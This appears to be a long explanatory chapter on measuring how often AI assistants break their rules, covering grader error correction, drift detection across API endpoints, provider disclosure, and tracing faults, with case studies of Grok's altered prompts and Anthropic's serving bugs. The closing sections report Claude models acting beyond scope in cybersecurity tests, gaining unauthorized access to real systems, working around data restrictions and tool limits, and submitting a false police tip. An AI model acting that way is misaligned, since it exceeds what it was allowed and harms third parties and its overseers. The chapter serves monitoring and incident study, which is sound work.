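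For rare departures, it is often better to use the stratified sampling described earlier, with the model's flags as the filter. If people graded about 460 flagged conversations and 1,540 unflagged ones, the margin would be about ±0.13 points for the same 2,000 human grades. This method doesn't require an estimate of the model's sensitivity or specificity. However, people would find only about one departure, on average, among the unflagged conversations they graded, so the true uncertainty extends further upward than the margin suggests.

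Old human grades can also bias the estimate. Suppose the retailer measures the model grader's errors in March, and in April the true departure rate rises to 5%. The grader would flag 5.45% of conversations. Rogan–Gladen would correctly give 5% if the grader's sensitivity and specificity had not changed. PPI with the March grades would give 4.5%, and PPI++ with the March grades and the same $\lambda$ would give only about 1.7%, because it relies mostly on the old human rate. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason. A team that has people grade some new conversations every month can use PPI++ without this problem.

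Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a checklist for reporting such results. Someone reading a departure rate that came from a model grader should be able to find:

- whether the rate is raw or corrected, and by which method
- how many human grades the correction used, and which system's replies people graded
- the grader's sensitivity and specificity, with intervals
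- which sources of uncertainty the margin of error includes

### What a grader can't see

All of these corrections treat the human grades as correct. If people and the model read the same incomplete record, they will miss the same departures, and the model will appear more sensitive than it is.

If the log contains the conversation but not the result of the order lookup, the assistant's statement "your refund has been approved" could be correct or invented. Zhang and colleagues found that their grader rarely caught wrong prices, because it did not compare the price in the reply with the contents of the cart. They suggest giving the grader the state of the order before and after each turn.

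Earlier turns matter for the same reason. One simulated customer of the ordering agent asked what was in the cart, then mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A grader that reads only the last reply would see a polite confirmation and miss the allergy.

Hidden reasoning is harder to replace. An outside grader that sees only the final answer can't apply OpenAI's definition of fabricated facts, which depends on the model's reasoning. It could still apply a different rule, such as whether the answer contains an unsupported claim, but the resulting rate would not be comparable to OpenAI's.

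Other claims have to be checked against information outside the transcript. A grader can't tell from the conversation alone whether the courier delivers on Saturdays, and a model grader may accept the claim because it sounds reasonable. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking questions whose answers they control. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked models about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, so any specific detail in an answer was unsupported. For live traffic, the shop needs to give its grader access to the courier's timetable or send those cases to a person.

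The codebook should let graders answer "can't tell from this record," because forcing a yes or no would hide the range of possible departure rates. If graders choose "can't tell" for 5% of conversations and find departures in another 1%, the departure rate in the sample is between 1% and 6%.

### Whether the errors cancel in a comparison

A team that only wants to know whether a new version is better than the old one might reasonably skip correcting for the grader's errors. The same grader makes the same mistakes on both versions, so its bias should cancel out when the team subtracts one rate from the other. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, makes this argument for graders that are less capable than the models they judge, except when a change falls entirely within the grader's blind spots.

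The argument is right about the direction of change if sensitivity and specificity stay the same and the grader does better than chance. The measured difference is then the true difference multiplied by $s_e + s_p - 1$, which is 0.89 for the retailer's grader. Ratios are distorted much more. If the true departure rate doubled from 0.5% to 1%, the share flagged would rise by less than a third, from 1.45% to 1.89%.

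But a new version can also change how often the grader makes mistakes. Suppose the retailer's new assistant writes warmer replies, such as "we'll get this sorted out for you," and the grader mistakes more of them for promises. If the grader's specificity fell from 99% to 98.5%, the share flagged would rise from 1.45% to 1.94% with no change in the true rate, which is slightly more than it would rise if the true rate doubled.

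Crayton found evidence that a grader's errors can differ between conditions in an experiment on how follow-up messages affect models' answers. The automatic grader agreed with the reference labels on 92.4% of 288 responses, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% for one kind of message to 33.3% for another. Those two rates come from only 38 and 21 responses, and a test across all six kinds did not rule out chance. The results from 300 matched cases are more convincing. By the grader's labels, an expression of confidence by the user raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points more than a neutral message did. By the reference labels, the difference was 2.3 points and could have been zero. The reference labels came from another model rather than from people, so they show that the two graders' errors differed between conditions, but not which grader was right.

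Comparisons between different models can fail even more badly. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but Mistral Large's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Applying one Rogan–Gladen correction to both models made the error worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind. Mistral Large could hardly distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did considerably better with Qwen's, so one set of error rates could not describe both. PPI++ with separate human grades for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

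A team replacing one model with another should therefore have people grade some conversations from both versions, mixed together and without labels. If the grader's error rates look similar for both versions, the raw comparison is probably good enough to show which is better. If they differ, the team needs a separate correction for each version. Kaplan's null test, which compares two samples from an unchanged model, would not reveal such a difference, because the grader's errors are the same in both samples. The team should also keep the grader's model and prompt fixed, or regrade the old conversations if either changes.

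## Detecting changes in behavior after launch

Suppose the kettle shop's assistant made unauthorized refund promises in 1% of refund conversations in March and in 3% in June. Nobody at the shop remembers changing anything. *Drift* is a change over time in the behavior of a system that its users or operators take to be the same, and it can come from three places:

- The model or its serving stack changed. The developer may have put a new model behind the old name, or a cloud company may have moved it to different hardware.
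- The shop changed its prompt, settings or documents. An edit to one help article can be enough.
- The customers changed. A faulty batch of kettles brings in angrier people.

Stanford HAI's *What is Model Drift?* attributes drift to real-world data that no longer match the training data. A manager who relied on that definition would look only for changes in the customers and could overlook a model update or an edited prompt.

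Sampled traffic reflects all of these changes at once. To separate them, the manager also needs *fixed probes*, which are test messages that stay the same every time:

| What the manager checks | Model or serving stack | Shop's prompt, settings, documents | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probes to the model, with a frozen prompt and settings | Yes | No | No |
| Fixed probes to the live assistant | Yes | Yes | No |
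| Sampled traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If both sets of probes give steady results while the rate in traffic triples, the customers have probably changed, or the probes don't cover the conversations that now go wrong. For example, the assistant might break the rule in 0.5% of conversations when customers ask once and in 5.5% when they keep pushing. If the share who push rose from 10% to 50%, the overall rate would rise from 1% to 3% with no change in the assistant. Reporting the two groups separately would show that the rate within each group had stayed the same.

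### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of drift in language models, tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. In one test, the models were told to think step by step and say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

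The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that some of the results reflected changes in format or habits rather than a loss of ability. The figures on primes largely support them. The June version of GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite. Half of the numbers were composite, so answering this way would score about 50%. On a test of only primes, it would have scored about 2%.

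The June version had also stopped writing out its working. When the researchers asked for a bare yes or no, the March version scored only 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. About three quarters of the original drop disappears when neither version shows its working. The code-writing test also depended on format, because a program counted as correct only if it ran exactly as the model returned it.

A changed habit can still be a departure from a system's specification, even if the underlying ability is intact. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the June version did not follow that instruction. Chen and colleagues also found that it failed most of a set of simple instructions that the March version had usually followed.

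Drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers also checked how often a version gave a different answer when asked the same question again, and Kaplan cites their figures of 2.8% and 7.0%. But OpenAI openly offered the two versions as separate, dated releases, so the study doesn't show that a model can change while its name stays the same.

### Checking whether the model has changed

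Running a benchmark every few hours to detect changes in a model's behavior is expensive. DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that costs about 14 cents a year to run hourly at GPT-4.1's prices.

They send the model a single letter, "x," and ask for one token in return. Some APIs also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. These numbers contain much more information than the token itself, but they vary slightly between identical requests, so checking whether they are equal would not work. The researchers instead average each token's log probability over several requests in two periods and calculate the typical difference:

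$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|,$$

where $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$ in the two periods and $n$ is the number of tokens. To see whether $S$ is larger than chance would produce, they repeatedly shuffle all the responses into two random groups and count how often those groups differ by as much. This is a *permutation test*. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of extra training.

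Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. An *endpoint* is one model as one provider serves it. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three involved open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and which customers might expect to stay the same. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

These changes are only suspected, because nobody outside the providers knows what happened. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details about earlier ones, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. The researchers therefore set a strict threshold, flagging a change only when $S$ rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They probably missed small changes, and also gradual ones because they compared each day with the day before. The method also requires log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints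 they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return them.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only the model's ordinary output. Their method, B3IT, relies on *border inputs*, which are prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. At a very low temperature, even a tiny change breaks the tie. If the scores of the two tokens differ by $d$, the leading token's share is

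$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}.$$

If two tokens have equal logits and an update creates a gap of 0.01 between them, the leading token's probability at a temperature of 1 rises from 50% to 50.25%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to more than 99.99%.

To find border inputs, the team sends many one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. It found at least one on about three quarters of 131 endpoints. For monitoring, it collects 50 reference answers to each border input, then compares three new answers with them at each check. When two answers are equally likely, three draws will all match a quarter of the time, so one check of one prompt is weak evidence. The team therefore used up to five prompts per endpoint and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

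B3IT checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one, in which the company redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. Like log-probability tracking, B3IT looks only at the start of a reply, so it could miss a change that only makes answers shorter.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, compare short answers instead of single tokens. Their system, Stability Monitor, makes 800 requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers end up close together. For each prompt it then calculates the *energy distance* between old answers $X$ and new answers $Y$:

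$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|-\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|-\mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|.$$

For each prompt, the system takes twice the average distance between an old answer and a new one, then subtracts the average distance between two old answers and the average distance between two new ones. The result is zero, apart from sampling noise, if nothing has changed. The system adds up the results for all the prompts and applies a permutation test to the total.

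In controlled tests, Stability Monitor detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and lower numerical precision at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In November 2025, the team monitored Kimi K2 at several providers. The model was completely stable at Moonshot, its developer, but nearly every check at DeepInfra triggered an alarm. DeepInfra may have been updating constantly or routing requests to a mixture of machines. The following month, another provider, Parasail, confirmed that a flagged change was a switch of hardware supplier.

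None of these methods measures a departure rate. An update can change the answer to "x" without affecting how the assistant handles refunds. When a cheap method detects a change, the shop can run probes for its own rules, such as 50 fixed refund conversations with 20 replies to each. It should also run those probes on a schedule, because an outdated help article can cause wrong replies without affecting a test of the bare model.

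### What providers disclose and what the law requires

A manager would rather read about an update than infer it from statistics. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, scored nine model developers and seven hosting companies on what they tell the public. The developers averaged 44% of the available points:

| What the developer provides | Developers |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 of 9 |
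| Public release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Documentation of a name that customers can pin to one fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| Notes on changed behavior in existing versions | At most 4 of 9 |
| A list showing which version each general name currently refers to | 2 of 9 |
| A way to verify that the served model is the one in the safety report | 0 of 9 |

One person did the scoring, although a co-author checked the evidence. The scores measure disclosure, so a low score doesn't mean a company changes its models often. But companies do change which release a general name refers to. DeepSeek, for example, documented ten successive releases under the name "deepseek-chat" in 19 months.

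Pinning a dated version helps, but the system around the model may still change. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) analyzed 69,600 observations of the configuration code that OpenAI returns with its answers. Over two months and six model names, it found no endpoint stable enough for the code to identify one system reliably, even among dated versions. This is compatible with the log-probability study, which detected no changes, because a provider can change its servers without visibly affecting the answers. The shop should log the model name and any configuration code with every reply.

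Abraham and Bucknall also found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking or competitive use in their terms of service. It is worth a shop reading its supplier's terms before it checks its own assistant. Such checks are hardly competitive use, but they could count as benchmarking, which Cohere's terms, for example, mention explicitly.

Legal duties to monitor models after release fall mainly on the companies that develop the most capable ones. The EU's AI Act imposes documentation, transparency and monitoring requirements on developers of general-purpose models, and additional requirements if the models pose systemic risks. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to inspect such models and fine their providers, The Next Web reported that month. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to disclose and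 justify any "substantial modification". That law has been in force since January 2026 and also requires incident reports within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Neither law is likely to give the shop much warning. Abraham and Bucknall point out that terms such as "substantial" rarely come with a behavioral threshold. The Commission's guidance gives a computing-power threshold, but it mainly concerns further training and would not cover a new system prompt. Abraham and Bucknall propose also requiring developers to log changes to prompts, safety filters and routing, and to update their documentation when behavior on a large set of fixed prompts shifts beyond a specified limit.

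### When the users change

The abstract of *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) reports the strongest-sounding figure on changing users, a "73% average loss" across 192 settings. The figure measures how often one model lost to another, not how much performance models lost.

They took real prompts from WildChat and trained two copies of the same small model. One copy learned from prompts that matched the test, such as those from Paris, and the other from prompts that didn't, such as those from Tokyo. Both then answered new prompts from Paris, and GPT-4o chose the better answer. The mismatched copy lost 73% of these comparisons on average:

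| What differed between training and test | Lost | Won | Similarity of prompts (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 0.54 |
| User group | 87% | 2% | 0.61 |
| Location | 88% | 1% | 0.05 |

The result for time, which matters most for drift, was fairly close to even. This may be partly because the matching copy learned from all the months up to the test, so the two copies shared much of their training data. The table also shows that prompts differed slightly less between user groups than between time periods, yet the loss rate was far higher for user groups. Similarity of prompts is therefore a poor guide to how much a change in users will hurt performance.

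The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers trained them specifically on WildChat conversations. The shop's assistant runs on a much larger model trained on far more varied requests. The study supports monitoring who is asking and what they ask, but it gives no estimate of how much worse the assistant will get. In a small sample that the researchers read by hand, later prompts tended to be longer and contain more formatting instructions. The shop can track similar features, such as message length, language and the share of customers who mention a refund.

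Another popular statistic is that 91% of models degrade over time, sometimes retold as 91% of models in production. NannyML and Fiddler AI, which both sell monitoring software, use it in the headlines *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* (2023) and *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time*. The figure comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which studied how quality declines with time since a model's last training. According to a blog summary, *ai aging*, the study tested four kinds of model, from linear regression to a small neural network, on 32 data sets from healthcare, weather, airport traffic and finance.

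The 91% is the share of models that got worse in that experiment, not in a survey of models that companies were running. None of the four kinds of model tested was a large language model. The result is a good reason to retrain a model that forecasts airport traffic, but it is very weak evidence about whether a shop's AI assistant will get worse.

### Testing the test

A monitoring report of "no change" may only mean that the test was too weak to detect a change. Kaplan adapts a remedy from laboratories, where technicians check a scale's readings against each other and against known weights.

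His *null test* compares two runs of an unchanged model, so any difference between them is noise. Across 40 versions of his models, the two runs typically differed by about three percentage points on questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would take more access than its task needed. The difference looked statistically significant in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance at the 5% level.

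Kaplan trained two small open models on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that were subtly harmful, so that each model received a *known dose* of harmful data. A good test should show a larger change as that share rises.

He then calculates the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. With 30 questions in six wordings each, that change was about three percentage points for a model that nearly always answered well and 6.5 to 11 points for less consistent models. Detecting a change half as large requires four times as many questions. A better grader would hardly help, because most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers.

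When Kaplan finds no change, he reports how large a change could still be there. One model trained on 75% harmful answers, Qwen3.5-9B, appeared unchanged to within three points. But that was with its reasoning switched on. These are the changes in its rate of acceptable answers about self-interest, in percentage points, compared with a copy trained only on correct medical advice:

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
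|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

Without reasoning, the same weights gave much worse answers. In a separate experiment, about 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before the model had finished, removed roughly four fifths of the shift at the 75% dose. The reasoning was acceptable about as often as the answers, so Kaplan doesn't think the model reached bad conclusions in its reasoning and then hid them.

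Kaplan tested only small models that he had deliberately altered, not providers' updates, so it is unclear how often this happens in practice. But a shop that lowers its reasoning effort to save money should rerun its probes at the new setting, since earlier results may not apply. Its null test should also compare runs from different days, because Kaplan's readings varied by up to about three points between servers, and an API customer can't choose the server.

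An overall score can hide a change too. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found no clear shift in the average over seven kinds of behavior, although acceptable answers about self-interest had fallen by about 18 points. A team should therefore track each rule separately, which means running many more tests and getting more false alarms.

### Setting an alarm

Suppose a large retailer grades 10,000 refund conversations in each of two periods and finds 50 departures in the first and 80 in the second. The combined rate is 0.65%, and the difference in standard errors is

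$$z=\frac{0.0080-0.0050}{\sqrt{0.0065\times0.9935\times\left(\frac{1}{10{,}000}+\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)}}\approx 2.6.$$

If nothing had changed, chance would produce a difference at least this large less than 1% of the time. For a single planned comparison, that is fairly good evidence of a real rise.

Suppose the retailer tests 20 rules every day and sounds an alarm whenever a result would occur by chance less than 5% of the time ($z$ beyond 1.96). Over a 30-day month, those 600 tests will produce about 30 false alarms even if nothing changes. With about one false alarm a day, staff will soon stop checking them.

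Raising the threshold to 3.3 would cut this to about one false alarm every two months, but the retailer would miss more real changes. With a baseline of 50 departures, the alarm would trigger at 89 instead of 72. A better solution is to grade a fresh sample after each alarm and act only if the second result crosses 1.96 in the same direction. The second sample would confirm about one false alarm in 40, or fewer than one a month. The baseline should cover many weeks, because an unusually low one could cause the same false alarm twice.

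Teams that keep comparing new results with one baseline can also use *e-values*, as Leshin and colleagues do. An e-value is a running score. While nothing changes, its average stays at or below 1, and it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however many times the team checks.

All of these thresholds assume that the true rate stays constant between real changes, but it usually doesn't. The ChatGPT misbehavior rates from Williams and colleagues, for example, typically varied more within a release than between releases. Only the largest changes, above the 75th percentile, were greater between releases.

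A team would miss much of this movement if it tested only on release days, and would get too many alarms if it allowed only for sampling error. If the retailer's true rate normally varied between periods with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, the rise from 50 to 80 departures would have a $z$ of about 1.6. Clustered departures would weaken the evidence further. The retailer should estimate the normal variation between periods from its own past results before setting a threshold.

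The kettle shop has far less data. If the manager reads all 100 refund conversations each week and the true breach rate is 1%, there will be one breach a week on average. An alarm set at four breaches a week would go off by mistake about once a year. It would have about a three in four chance of catching a rise to 5% in the first week, but only about a one in seven chance each week of catching a rise to 2%. To detect that smaller rise reliably, the shop would need roughly 2,300 replies before the change and as many after it. Collecting them from customer conversations would take almost a year, while collecting them with probes would take perhaps an afternoon.

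## Tracing a departure to its cause and fixing it

The kettle shop's assistant made unauthorized refund promises in 3% of refund conversations in June, up from 1% in March, and a second sample has confirmed the rise. The manager has to find out which layer is responsible. Before anyone edits the prompt or goes back to an older version, someone should save the failed conversations and everything the model received, because a fix can destroy the evidence.

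A sensible order starts with the cheapest checks:

1. Confirm what the model received. Compare the logged context, word for word, with the text the shop approved.
2. Replay the interaction many times with the same context and settings, and count the departures.
3. Run the same context on other builds of the software, other hardware and other providers.
4. Remove lines of the prompt one at a time, then retrieved documents and tool descriptions, and see which removals change the count.
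5. Suspect the model if the right instructions reached it and none of the earlier steps explains the failure.

Skipping a step can make a later result misleading. Removing lines from the approved prompt won't reveal the cause if the live system was using a different prompt, and an intermittent server fault can make a harmless line look like the cause. But timing sometimes justifies a shortcut. If the promises began on the day the provider released a new model version, the manager should try the old version first.

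One replay is rarely enough to reproduce a departure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 acted beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, someone who reran the test once would have about a 79% chance of missing the problem, and would need 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

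If the shop's assistant promises a refund in 18 of 20 replays, the cause is probably something in the context. One promise in 20 suggests chance, or a fault that affects only some requests. If the assistant never promises a refund in 20 replays, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, or the replay may lack something the original had, such as the result of an order lookup.

Removing prompt lines works best on conversations that fail often. If removing a line cuts the promise rate from 40% to 10%, about 30 runs of each version will usually reveal the difference. If it cuts the rate from 5% to 1%, the manager needs nearly 300 runs of each. Removing one line at a time also fails when either of two causes is enough to produce the behavior. If both "always resolve the complaint" and an outdated help article lead to promises, removing only one may change little, so the manager should also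 try removing several things together.

Symptoms can suggest where to look first:

| Symptom | Likely layer | Test that decides |
|---|---|---|
| The same odd statement in answers to unrelated questions | System prompt | Compare the logged prompt with the approved one |
| Good answers early on, bad ones late in a chat or after a break | Harness | Replay with the full history, then with the history the model actually received |
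| The same wrong fact every time | Retrieved document or tool | Correct the document or tool result and replay |
| Stray foreign characters or broken code in otherwise normal replies | Serving stack | Run the same context through another provider |
| Constant trouble for some users and none for others | Routing, or different builds | Group the failures by server, region and build |
| A sudden change on many unrelated tasks, with the same prompt | Model version or serving stack | Run the same context on the previous version |
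| Departures mainly when customers push | Model, or a conflict between rules | Try to write a compliant reply, then test the model with only the relevant rule |

These are only starting points. Chen and colleagues studied incidents at Microsoft and found that one symptom could have several causes. An unexpected answer might come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a bug or a customer's misuse of the service.

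### Grok's altered prompts

Three times in 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, ran with instructions that xAI later disowned. In February, users reading its public system prompt found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee and said the company removed the instruction as soon as people pointed it out.

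On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorization, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that xAI was introducing safeguards to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.

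The third failure began late on July 7, when an update to code that fed into Grok brought back a set of old instructions. Grok went on to produce the offensive posts remembered for the name "MechaHitler." The update was live for 16 hours, according to xAI's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Requiring review of every edit to the prompt file would not necessarily catch this, because the instructions came in through other code.

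Outsiders can't check most of xAI's explanations, but if those explanations are right, Grok's behavior in May and July came largely from following its instructions. A grader who judged those replies against the live prompt might have found few departures. Graders therefore have to judge replies against a separately stored, approved copy of the prompt.

The shop can automate this comparison. Its software can calculate a short fingerprint of the fixed instructions after the harness has assembled them, log it with every reply, and alert the manager if it doesn't match the fingerprint of an approved version. A fingerprint of the prompt file alone would miss any instructions that other code adds during assembly.

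### Three serving faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, Claude's answers got worse for some users even though nobody had changed the model or the users' prompts. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), Anthropic's account, traces the decline to three faults in the serving stack. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

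| Fault | Models | Period | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4 | Worse answers, often repeatedly for the same user |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | August 25 to 28; August 25 to September 2 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or syntax errors in code |
| Compiler fault in token selection | Haiku 3.5; probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Late August to September 4 (Haiku 3.5) or September 12 (Opus 3) | Poor word choices that came and went |

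The first fault sent some requests to servers set up for an upcoming version with a one-million-token context. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the fault much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

Routing was also "sticky," so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's next messages usually went there too. Some users would therefore have had a long run of bad answers while others, using the same model on the same day, had none. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

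The second fault was a wrong setting on the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that almost never belong in the text, such as a Thai character in an English sentence.

The third bug was the hardest to find. When Claude generates a token, the software keeps only the most likely candidates, typically enough to make up 99% or 99.9% of the probability, and draws from those. Finding them exactly was slow because each model runs across dozens of chips, so Anthropic used a faster, approximate method that should have made mistakes only among the least likely candidates. But a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method drop the most likely token.

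In the earlier toy example, the support assistant looked up the order 63.7% of the time and denied the request 1.9% of the time at a temperature of 1. If the software dropped the top choice and rescaled the rest, the model's scores would stay the same, but the assistant would never look up the order and would deny the request 5.2% of the time.

Anthropic had unknowingly hidden this bug for months. In December 2024, its engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared at a temperature of zero, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. In August they rewrote the code to fix it and removed the workaround, which exposed the deeper compiler bug. Anthropic has since switched to the exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

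### Why Anthropic took weeks to find them

The three faults overlapped, and each produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints looked like random decline rather than three specific problems. The causes became clear gradually. On September 9, Anthropic listed two bugs in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), which match the routing and compiler faults, and said it was still looking into complaints about Opus 4.1. The postmortem eight days later added the corrupted output, which had affected that model.

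Anthropic's evaluations were not sensitive enough to detect the decline. A fault affecting 0.8% of requests could lower a benchmark score by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if every misrouted request produced a wrong answer. Claude also often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that writes a stray character may see the error message, correct the line and pass the test. The score is then unchanged, although the user gets slower, clumsier work. Counting failed steps and retries as well as final results would make such a fault easier to detect.

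Privacy rules also limited what Anthropic's engineers could read, especially in conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Those rules protect customers, but the engineers needed some of those conversations to reproduce the bugs. The compiler fault was especially hard to reproduce because its behavior could change with unrelated operations or when someone turned on debugging tools. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled that model back as a precaution.

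Complaints rose sharply on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic had no clear way to connect them to recent infrastructure changes. Any team can keep one dated list of every change to its prompts, documents, software and servers, and check it whenever complaints jump. The shop's list would be short and might show that someone edited the returns article in May.

Customers could have partly traced the cause by comparing providers. The corrupted output and the compiler fault did not affect Claude on other companies' platforms. On Amazon Bedrock, one of these platforms, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. At the worst hour, 100 new sessions sent directly to Anthropic would have included about 16 misrouted ones, compared with probably none on Bedrock. But earlier, when Anthropic's rate was 0.8%, a customer would have needed about 370 separate sessions for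 a 95% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, and the response might have looked fine.

Anthropic responded by building more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on its production systems, where they can catch routing errors. It still asks users to report bad answers.

### What larger collections of incidents show

Single incidents can give a false idea of what usually goes wrong. Chen and colleagues sorted severe incidents in Microsoft's AI services from June 2020 to February 2024 by root cause:

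| Root cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as failing hardware or networks | 27.2% |
| Configuration | 24.5% |
| Code bugs | 21.5% |
| Customers' incorrect use | 14.1% |
| Mistakes by operators | 12.7% |

None of these categories is the model itself, but these are records of cloud services that failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often the model causes a departure. A polite reply that breaks the model's instructions would seldom lead anyone to open a severe incident. It still makes sense to check the model last, because the other layers are easier to check and a fault in any of them can look like a bad model.

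A newer collection of incidents has the same limitation. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) analyzed all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 in a Microsoft service that runs AI models. About 60% came from the software that runs the model's calculations, mostly because requests took too long or the system ran out of resources. Automatic monitors caught about 74% of the incidents before customers reported them, which looks much better than the 61.7% in the earlier study.

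However, all 156 incidents had an error code, such as the one a server returns when it fails to answer. Only about five involved invalid output caused by a wrong setting. The 74% therefore shows how well monitoring catches failures that produce error codes, and is weak evidence of whether it would detect a fluent reply promising a refund.

Both studies also show that a service can be restored without fixing the cause. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents in the earlier study, but engineers resolved only 7.6% of incidents with a code fix. They often chose a faster remedy, such as returning to an older version, and 19.7% of incidents cleared up without intervention. In the newer study, engineers took no action beyond monitoring in 48% of cases. Such responses can be sensible during an outage, but the same fault may recur if the team does nothing more.

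### Unintended actions on real websites

Finding one failure should prompt a search for others like it. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found the same four cases and nothing else as severe.

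A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behavior. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. The cases come from tests and internal use, so they are weak evidence of how often customers' agents do such things.

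In one of the tests, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a false tip. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on September 28, 72 days later. The police, who had received the tip as spam, called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had a record of the failure the whole time but could not act on it until someone read it or a monitor flagged it.

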